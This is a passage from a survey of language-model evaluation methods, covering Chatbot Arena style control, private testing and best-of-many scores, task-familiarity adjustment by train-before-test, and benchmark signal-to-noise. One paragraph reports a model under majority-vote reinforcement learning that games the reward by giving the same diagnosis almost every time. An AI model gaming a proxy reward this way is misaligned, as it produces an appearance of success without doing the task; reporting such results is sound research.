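The regression has no term for reasoning, so the length coefficient includes part of the benefit of reasoning. As a result, style control lowers the scores of models that write more because they reason more.

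Suppose model E leads model F by 0.20 in β, which means a 55% chance of winning, and E's answers are one unit longer on average. Subtracting LMSYS's length coefficient of 0.249 puts F ahead by about 0.05. But if half of that coefficient came from better reasoning, only about 0.125 should be subtracted, and E would still lead by 0.075. The votes alone cannot show which model is better.

A randomised trial could separate some of these effects. The site could randomly show voters a finished answer either with or without headers, bold text and lists. The words would be the same in both versions, and with enough votes other differences between the two groups would average out, so the difference in win rates would be the effect of formatting.

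Length is harder to test this way because lengthening an answer also adds content. Hu and colleagues found that an AI judge rewarded relevant detail but not repetition, so a trial with human voters would need to test padding and useful detail separately. Randomly instructing models to write more would measure the effect of the instruction, including any improvement in the content.

LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang), the version of the post now on Arena's website, repeats the warning and still lists the trials as future work.

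### Whether style is a nuisance

Whether the site should remove the effect of style depends on what the ranking is meant to measure, however accurately that effect is estimated. If the goal is to measure what people prefer, the votes do so directly, and a clear layout or a friendly tone is a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. LMArena (now Arena) listed tone, formatting and emotional resonance alongside helpfulness as components of human preference. By that definition, the uncorrected ranking is the better proxy.

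If the goal is to measure a model's accuracy or capability, style is a nuisance to the extent that it wins votes without making the answer more correct. A company that feeds a model's answers into another program has no use for bold text, but someone choosing a customer service chatbot may care a great deal about tone.

Style is sometimes part of the task. When a user asks for an insult, a very negative answer does what she asked, so controlling for tone removes some of the credit the model should get for following the request. The site publishes text rankings both with and without style control, which lets readers choose. The default still matters because many people will look only at the first ranking they see.

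### Private testing and the best of many scores

In April 2025 Chatbot Arena had a dispute with Meta over the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena added the public version to the site separately.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million battles involving 243 models and found that it was common for large companies to try out models on Arena's voters. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

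Companies could test several versions of a model under false names and publish only the score of the version they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, plus another 16 from Meta on the vision leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories.

A company that publishes the best of several scores will tend to pick a lucky one, like the developer who keeps the best of twenty training runs. Here, luck matters because each score comes from a limited number of votes. If the errors in the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gain depends only on the number of versions and the standard deviation of the errors.

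| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Gain if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting the same Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them. Arena replied that the difference was noise because the margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise.

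The size of the advantage is less certain. In their summary, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in a simulation, but in their main text they report about 50 points from 20 versions. By the calculation above, gains this large would require the versions' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. That spread could include real differences between versions as well as luck. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

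Arena also argued that the gain disappears as new votes come in. Suppose a lucky version is overrated by 20 points after 2,000 votes. If the next 2,000 votes are free of selection, the combined score is about 10 points too high, and after 18,000 such votes it is about 2 points too high. In September 2025 the site began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until the models had received enough votes after release.

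New votes correct for luck but not for real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Some of that gap may be noise, but if voters really prefer the first version, its advantage will last as new votes come in. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. This is reasonable if Arena's voters represent the model's future users, but otherwise a company may only be finding the version that suits the leaderboard.

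The two sides also disagreed about whether the testing policy was secret. Arena was right that it had disclosed private testing, since its March 2024 policy offered anonymous testing of unreleased models and allowed companies to withdraw them (LMSYS, 2024). But Arena also promised to state explicitly in future that companies could test multiple versions, which suggests that this part had not been clear. It said that any company could test multiple versions if the site had capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

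### Unequal access to votes and questions

Companies with more models on the site also collect more of its users' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. At their peak, individual models from OpenAI and Google took part in 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

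Arena also objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put the figure at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about whether "open" includes open-weight models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for fully open-source models alone, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, using GPT-4o to judge its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

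| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve. Arena pointed out that an AI judge had marked the answers, so the experiment did not measure a gain in Arena votes. How much the leaderboard is affected is therefore unknown, but some effect is plausible because users often ask the same questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025. In July 2025 Arena tightened its limits on how many votes the most repeated questions can contribute.

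Models that leave the site can also make the rankings less accurate. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the conditions of comparison stay the same. If users start asking more programming questions, a retired model that is good at programming cannot benefit, and its old results can distort the scores of the models it once played.

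### Why style control cannot correct for selection

Style control compares the two answers in a battle, but a company chooses its best version by comparing scores after the battles are over. The two copies of Aya Vision 8B were the same model, so their answers had the same typical length and formatting. Removing the effect of style would therefore leave most of the 17-point gap between their scores.

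Adding a term for "best of 27 versions" to the regression would not work either, because it would apply in exactly the same battles as the selected model's own strength, β. The regression could not separate the two effects, no matter how many votes were collected. Correcting for selection requires either knowing how many versions a company tested and how they scored, or collecting new votes that were not used to choose the model.

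For a similar reason, the regression can't correct for training on Arena's questions. Such training can improve a model's answers to those questions without changing their length or layout, and the regression can't distinguish this from a general improvement.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every tested version's score and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows multiple private versions and shares their results only with the company. Arena's policy, updated in April (Arena, 2026), requires companies to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release, and the site removes a model if the two differ. This should prevent another case like Llama 4 Maverick, but a company can still test 27 versions on voters and release the one they prefer. Ranking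 rules that near-copies of a model cannot affect, covered later, address a related problem among published models.

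## Training every model on the task before testing it

Practice on similar questions can raise a model's score on fixed-answer benchmarks, as it can in Arena's votes, without making the model more capable in general. If two models know the same facts but only one has trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions, that model will probably score higher on a multiple-choice test.

Task familiarity is how well a model's training happened to prepare it for a test's format and kind of task. It is a nuisance factor when the evaluator wants to compare knowledge or reasoning. It differs from contamination, where the test's own questions or answers are in the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not regard training for a kind of task as cheating, and developers describe it openly. Qwen and Olmo 1.7 had instructions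 with answers in their pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns to predict words. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining text by testing different mixtures on benchmarks, which favours text that suits the benchmarks even if nobody intends it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures familiarity and leaks separately. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of 89 programming tasks in their original form, but only 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. To find leaks, the study checks whether a model states hidden test rules that were not in its instructions.

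### Giving every model the same practice

Banning practice would be difficult, because companies rarely publish their training data and nobody can say exactly where good training ends and practice for the test begins. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose more practice instead:

1. Collect training examples of the kind of task in the benchmark, leaving out the test questions themselves.
2. Fine-tune every model on the same examples, which means continuing its training on them for a short time.
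3. Test the fine-tuned models and compare their scores.

For MMLU, they trained each model on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they used about 600,000 problems from two public collections. They trained each model on the full set of examples three times.

The method assumes that practice eventually stops helping and that every model gets enough to reach that point. For example, a score might be the sum of a model's knowledge and its familiarity with the task, with familiarity adding at most 20 points.

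| | Knowledge | Familiarity | Score as released | Score after enough practice | Score after too little practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 50 | 4 | 54 | 70 | 62 |
| Model H | 45 | 18 | 63 | 65 | 64 |

H leads G by nine points as released, but G leads by five once both have the full 20 points for familiarity. In the last column, practice closes only half of each model's gap to 20 points, and H still leads. An evaluator who saw only that column could not tell whether H led because of greater knowledge or because G had too little practice.

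### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have had pretraining but no further training as chatbots. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split them at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention practice for benchmark tasks at about that time. They then estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens, and fitted this formula:

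accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is compute, and c is the point where scores begin to rise above r. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

Newer models led older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. After every model received the same training on the task, both gaps shrank to about half a point and were no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from this training, often rising from chance level by more than ten points.

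This result alone does not prove that familiarity caused the lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to create the same lead on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice examples and compared them with the originals. In another experiment, they changed only the format of the questions in two more benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap before equal practice | Gap after |
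|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, lettered options | ARC | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, lettered options | HellaSwag | 11.4 | 0.9 |

(The gaps are in percentage points, without their signs.)

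The comparison among older models is the best evidence for the method because the right answer is known. The two groups are the same models, except that one group was trained on the task, so a good adjustment should leave no difference between them. This one left almost none.

The experiment with ARC and HellaSwag makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation. Evaluators normally score these benchmarks by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. In that format, newer models had no significant lead, but they led by more than eleven points when the same questions came with options labelled A to D. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats. Removing the lettered options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8.

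After the adjustment, scores still rose with compute, and the formula explained 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. The adjustment also changed many comparisons between models. Models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved 16. Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but after equal training on the task, the three families performed about equally well for their compute.

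A newer model that only matches an older one trained with the same compute can still be an improvement if it costs less to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, and the two took similar amounts of compute to train, but Llama 3 8B costs much less to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters.

A gap remained on some harder benchmarks. Newer models led by 3.6 points on MMLU Pro before practice and 2.4 after. On the hardest problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, they led by 1.6 before and 1.3 after. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice examples did not match these tests well enough. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This supports their explanation for MMLU Pro, but a real difference in ability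 could also account for part of the gap.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models perform at chance level and larger ones suddenly improve. When models were first trained on the task, the improvement began in much smaller models. Older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of training compute. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they began to beat chance at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less. On GSM8K, training on 320,000 examples reduced the compute at which improvement began by a factor of 17.

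Some of the smaller models evidently had knowledge that their scores did not reflect, because they could not yet use it in the test's format. A competing explanation for the jump in scores is the accuracy metric, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. But the metric cannot fully explain the jump on MMLU, which remained under the Brier score, a measure based on the probabilities a model assigns to the options (a later section covers such likelihood-based metrics).

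Training on the task also made it easier to predict large models' accuracy from that of small ones. Among older models, a straight line relating MMLU accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before this training and 95% after training on 64,000 examples.

### Rankings on 24 benchmarks

If familiarity distorts each benchmark differently, removing it should make benchmarks agree more about which models are better. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 models. To reduce computation, they trained a small number of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged.

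The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 before training to 0.76 after it. This means that two benchmarks put, on average, 76% of model pairs in the same order before training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It rose most for NQ-Open, where models answer factual questions without a list of options, and whose average tau with the other benchmarks went from 0.23 to 0.74.

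Putting five solved examples in the prompt is a much cheaper form of practice, but it raised the average only to 0.61.

The choice of benchmarks may make the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models did not improve on them after training. Those are the benchmarks where one would expect the method to work worst.

The study also compared the benchmark rankings with rankings by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The texts were encyclopedia articles, online forum questions and scientific abstracts, all from 2025, after the models' release. With training before testing, the average tau between perplexity and benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74.

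For base models, perplexity rankings before any fine-tuning agreed with benchmark rankings after it (tau = 0.78). Fine-tuning could not have affected the earlier measurement, so the agreement seems to come from something the models already had. For models already trained to follow instructions, tau was only 0.51, probably because such training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

### One number for each model

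Zhang and colleagues put all the scores in a table with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. Such a table, or matrix, has rank one if every entry is the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark, so a single number per model is enough to know its place on every benchmark. For example, if three models have the numbers −1, 0 and 2, and two benchmarks have the numbers 5 and 10, then the scores, measured from each benchmark's average level, are −5, 0 and 10 on the first benchmark and −10, 0 and 20 on the second.

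The real table was close to this after training. The best single factor explained 86% of the variation, up from 70%, and 93% among Qwen models alone.

A model's scores on different benchmarks are substantially correlated even without the extra training. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known scores. When two models are at least five points apart on a benchmark, the predictions rank the better one higher 92.1% of the time.

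### What agreement between benchmarks can show

Agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence that their rankings are right. If every benchmark ranked models alphabetically by name, tau would be 1 for every pair. High agreement shows that the benchmarks have something in common, but that may not be the quality the evaluator wants to measure.

The common factor here may largely be training compute, since the two rise together. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the largest will outscore the smallest on almost any sensible test. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the agreement among models of similar size.

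| Parameters, in billions | Average tau, direct testing | Average tau, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Training helped in every group, but agreement among the larger models stayed low. A tau of 0.28 means that two benchmarks order 64% of model pairs the same way, and random rankings would manage 50%. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because holding size constant removes the main difference between the models. But someone choosing a model usually has a size in mind already, and for her the figure of 0.76 is too optimistic. (Some of the groups contain as few as five models, so the separate figures are rough.)

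Training could also increase agreement by removing real differences. Suppose one model is good at medicine and another at mathematics because of what each learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning both on mathematics may teach the medical model some mathematics, which would narrow the gap between them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller factors in the untrained scores reflect exposure to particular tasks. But models also become good at mathematics through exposure to it, so familiarity is partly a mediator, like the rounds of checking in the earlier example of two coding models.

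How serious this problem is depends on the practice examples. Questions from other multiple-choice tests were enough to close the gap on ARC and HellaSwag, which suggests the models mainly learned the format. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems is less likely to have taught only a format.

### A version with one labelled example

The result also depends on which training examples the evaluator picks. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by over 16% depending on the collection. A difference that large could easily change which of two models scores higher. Some tests, such as the AIME mathematics competition, have no official training set.

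Wang and Heckel therefore replaced the training set with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones. Their method has two stages:

1. The model repeatedly attempts one question with a known answer, and training rewards correct attempts. This teaches it the format.
2. The model answers each benchmark question 32 times. Training treats its most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that agree with it. This stage uses the test questions but not their answers.

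Choosing a different question for the opening stage changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than 1%. The correlation between models' results on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

To check whether training on the test questions defeats the purpose of a test, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores were nearly the same, so the models had not merely adapted to the questions they were trained on.

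The majority vote is itself a proxy for correctness, and a model can game it by always giving the same answer. When Wang and Heckel skipped the training stage with known answers on a medical benchmark with four possible diagnoses, a small Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Its accuracy was 25.0%, the same as guessing. The training worked when they used both stages.

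Wang and Heckel also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better about mathematics. In published results, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27.07 points on average. After Wang and Heckel put all of them through both stages, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

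This was not a clean comparison, because the scores before training came from other researchers' papers and the scores after it came from Wang and Heckel's own tests. Their results for a Llama model on MATH500 show why this matters:

| Model | Published score | Score after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuned version (Oat-Zero) | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 |

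The fine-tuned version scored lower after extra training on the task. Either the training harmed it, or the two sets of tests used different prompts or other settings. Such differences could also explain some of the base model's large gain. Testing every model under the same settings before and after training would show how much of the 27 points came from familiarity with the task.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept their lead after the training. They were made by distillation, which trains a model to imitate the output of a stronger one, and Wang and Heckel take the lasting lead as a sign that distillation can improve reasoning itself. The result also shows that the procedure leaves some differences between models in place. However, the lead might instead come from an unusually large amount of earlier practice, if two short stages of training were not enough for the other models to catch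 up.

### Potential and released performance

Train-before-test measures what a model can do after further training, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. This is the right measure for a company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work, but not for someone who will use the model as released. On the medical benchmark, Gemma-3-1B chose the correct diagnosis in 42.3% of cases after Wang and Heckel's training, but in 21.9% as released, which is the relevant figure for a hospital that installs the released model.

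Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of score. One can predict the other poorly. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models' scores before and after fine-tuning and found correlations below 0.3 on two language benchmarks, WiC and MultiRC. A developer who used those benchmarks to choose which early version of a model to develop further could easily pick the wrong one.

*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tries to estimate a model's potential without the training, and reports a correlation of over 90% between its estimates and results after training. If that holds for new models, evaluators could train and test only the closest contenders.

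### Cost and permission

Fine-tuning the models took Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, while running the tests took 400. Wang and Heckel's version needs less compute. For one small model on GSM8K, it used 6.6 times as much as direct testing, while ordinary fine-tuning used 32 times as much. Their version does not suit programming tasks, where agreement between a model's answers is a poor sign that they are correct.

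Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could offset some of the extra work by running fewer benchmarks, since a ranking on one now carries over to others. That works for comparing large models with small ones, but rankings of similarly sized models agree poorly across benchmarks, so relying on fewer is risky for close decisions.

The evaluator also needs permission to train the models. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but some companies that sell access to their models don't easily allow it. Zhang and colleagues consider this the companies' fault and hope the method will give them a reason to allow training. Until they do, evaluators can only rank those models as released.

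## Choosing benchmark metrics that training noise disturbs least

Developers also use benchmarks to choose the text they will train a large model on. Training a large model on every candidate collection of text, or corpus, would cost too much, so they train a small model on each, compare the scores, and use the corpus that scores best for the large model. *Signal and Noise*, a paper from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research laboratory, describes this as the usual procedure there.

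The procedure works only if the ranking of the small models holds for the large ones, and chance can change that ranking. During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and its benchmark score goes up and down from one checkpoint to the next. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by 1.7 percentage points. A developer who compares two corpora by their models' final checkpoints may just be picking the model whose score happened to be high when training stopped.

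In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for the benchmarks that training noise disturbs least. With this approach, the evaluator mostly leaves scores unadjusted and chooses between benchmarks, or between ways of scoring the same benchmark. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena instead estimate the effect of a nuisance factor and subtract it.

### How often small models pick the right corpus

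Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of corpora that the small models put in the same order as the large ones:

decision accuracy = pairs in the same order at both sizes / all pairs

Without ties, this equals (tau + 1) / 2, so 80% corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.6.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, using three random seeds, which set a model's starting point and the order in which it reads the text. Ranking the corpora by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten question-answering benchmarks gave the same order as the largest models for about 80% of pairs. Individual benchmarks varied widely. Very small models were enough for ARC Easy, but BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was almost useless until the models were as large as the ones being predicted.

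A developer can't calculate decision accuracy for her own project without training the large models she is trying to avoid training. She needs a measure that correlates with decision accuracy but takes less compute.

### Signal and noise

Heineman and colleagues use two quantities:

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its final checkpoints / mean of those scores

signal = (highest score of any model − lowest score of any model) / mean score of the models

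The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal (relative dispersion) divided by the noise (relative standard deviation). The models used to measure signal should have had similar amounts of training compute, because otherwise the spread in their scores would mostly reflect their size.

Researchers can estimate training noise by comparing checkpoints from one run, which takes less compute than repeating the training. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting point and ten that differed only in the order of the training text. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86).

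Low noise alone does not make a benchmark useful. Suppose five models take two benchmarks, P and Q.

| | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the five models | 50.0, 50.2, 50.4, 50.6, 50.8 | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 |
| Standard deviation between checkpoints | 0.4 | 2 |
| Noise | 0.4 / 50.4 = 0.008 | 2 / 40 = 0.05 |
| Signal | 0.8 / 50.4 = 0.016 | 20 / 40 = 0.5 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 2 | 10 |
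| Chance of ordering two neighbouring models correctly | 64% | 96% |

The last row assumes that the variation is normally distributed and independent between models. P has about a sixth of Q's noise, but it is the worse choice because the models' scores on it are so close together.

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, found a real case when they adapted the ratio to games between language models. In Colonel Blotto, where two players divide their forces among several battlefields, ten models had average scores between 48.5 and 50.6, with margins of error of at most 0.5. In Cournot duopoly, where two firms decide how much to produce, the margins were as large as 2.9, but the scores ranged from 7.8 to 48.9, and the game separated the models best of the five tested. The games were also much noisier than ordinary tests. The share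 of model pairs that could be told apart levelled off only at about 150 repetitions, whereas about five bring much of the benefit on question-answering benchmarks.

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on language models for Portuguese, uses the same name for a different formula, which divides a model's mean score by its standard deviation. That formula doesn't measure how far apart the models are, so it would give P a value of 126 and Q a value of 20, even though Q is more useful for comparing models. The paper also checks whether scores rise during training, a test that P might pass or fail.

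The formula for signal also has a weakness, since it depends only on the best and worst models. If 24 models score 50 and one scores 10, the signal is 0.83, a very high value, yet the benchmark can't distinguish the two models in 276 of the 300 pairs.

### Evidence for the ratio

Heineman and colleagues tested the ratio on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, with 465 models:

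- 225 came from the 25 corpora of *DataDecide*.
- 27 formed a series of increasing size, for predicting large models from small ones.
- 20 were the repeated runs with different starting points or text order.
- 120 were late checkpoints of four models from Ai2's OLMo 2 family.
- 73 were open-weight models from other developers.

Across the benchmarks in OLMES, a standard set of question-answering tests, the correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and decision accuracy was 0.79. Signal alone and noise alone predicted decision accuracy poorly, because ranking two models reliably requires a gap between their scores that is large relative to the noise. For example, CommonsenseQA and MMLU have almost the same signal, 0.056 and 0.054, but CommonsenseQA has more than twice the noise. Scores from models with 150 million parameters ordered 68.7% of pairs correctly on CommonsenseQA and 89.0% on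 MMLU.

A correlation of 0.79 allows large exceptions. TriviaQA and SQuAD, two tests of short factual answers, have the highest ratios of all 30 benchmarks (27.9 and 23.8) when measured with one-billion-parameter models. Yet the 150-million-parameter models ordered only 68.3% and 59.7% of pairs correctly on them. Part of the reason may be that the ratio changes with model size, so a benchmark that separates one-billion-parameter models well may not separate 150-million-parameter models well.

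Heineman and colleagues also chose their measure of signal from more than 20 candidates because it correlated best with decision accuracy. Choosing a measure this way normally exaggerates the correlation, but that hardly matters here because the runner-up, the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean, did almost exactly as well.

Noise matters by itself when a developer wants to predict one large model's score instead of choosing between two models, because the score's variation limits how precisely anyone can reliably predict it. Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from those of smaller ones. The errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the large model's score varied more between checkpoints (a correlation of 0.65).

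A developer should measure the ratio at the model size where she will make her decision. On SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, the ratio fell from 8.7 among models comparable to the smallest OLMo 2 model to 2.0 among those comparable to the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. On a set of 500 difficult mathematics problems, it rose from 0.9 at the smallest size to 4.5 at 7 billion parameters.

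### Bits per byte

A small model may fail a mathematics problem at every checkpoint while the probability it assigns to the correct answer steadily rises. Bits per byte measures this progress even though accuracy on the problem stays at zero.

A language model assigns each token a probability based on everything before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm converts this to bits. A probability of one half is 1 bit, a quarter is 2 bits, and one in a billion is about 30 bits. The evaluator divides the answer's total bits by its length in bytes (storing an unaccented English letter takes one byte).

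bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the reference answer, given the question) / bytes in the answer

Lower bits per byte is better. Dividing by bytes matters because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each assign 30 bits to a 60-byte answer, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 15. The first scores 3 bits per token and the second scores 2, so the second looks better even though both gave the answer the same probability. Both score 0.5 bits per byte.

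Bits per byte is a neutral unit, but the way a model splits text can still affect how well it predicts the text and what it can do with what it has learned. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compared models that read tokens with models that read single bytes, and concluded that models with the same bits per byte on held-out text can have different benchmark results.

Heineman and colleagues scored all 30 benchmarks using both the usual metrics and bits per byte. The ratios in the table are for models with one billion parameters, and decision accuracy measures how well the ranking of models with 150 million parameters predicts the ranking of these larger models. MBPP and HumanEval consist of short programming tasks, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to.

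| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 | 49.7% | 75.0% |

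They report that decisions improved on 90% of the benchmarks. That figure seems to include ties, since their full results show 25 benchmarks improved, two unchanged and three worse. The last three rows of the table also show that the change in the ratio predicts the size of the gain poorly. On CommonsenseQA the ratio rose almost eightfold but decisions became slightly worse, while on WinoGrande the ratio fell but decisions became much better.

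### Predicting accuracy from probability

Decision accuracy uses the same score at both model sizes, so the gain on GSM8K means that the small models' bits per byte predict the large models' bits per byte. It doesn't show that the small models' bits per byte predict how many problems the large models will solve, which is presumably what the developer wants to know.

Magnusson and colleagues had already tried this harder test, ranking small models by the probability they gave to correct answers and large models by accuracy. Decision accuracy rose from about chance to about 80% on HumanEval and MBPP. It stayed near chance on two mathematics benchmarks, one of them GSM8K, and passed 80% there only when the large models were also ranked by probability.

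One possible reason is that one-billion-parameter models solve so few mathematics problems that their ranking by accuracy is mostly luck. In that case no proxy could predict that ranking, but probability may still better predict what much larger models will do. Testing this would require training larger models on the same corpora. Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether changing the target in this way is justified.

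They also found that probability loses its advantage as the small models grow. When the small models' compute was within a factor of ten of the large models', their accuracy usually predicted the large models' accuracy better than probability did. A developer might therefore use probability for the smallest experiments and accuracy for larger ones.

Two studies from 2026 used bits per byte to make new decisions. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) looked for the best batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Accuracy varied too much to show a clear pattern, but bits per byte gave smoother curves. Where those curves had a clear lowest point, it was close to a batch size of 64, which matched the result from the models' loss on held-out text. This agreement is reassuring about noise but less so about validity, because loss and bits per byte both measure probability.

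*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used bits per byte for GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval because its smaller models' accuracy was close to random. Across several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text, these scores followed curves that depended only on how well a model predicted held-out text. Average accuracy on five easier benchmarks followed the same kind of curve. The accuracy result is better evidence that probability tracks performance, at least among models with similar training.

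### Dropping subtasks and averaging checkpoints

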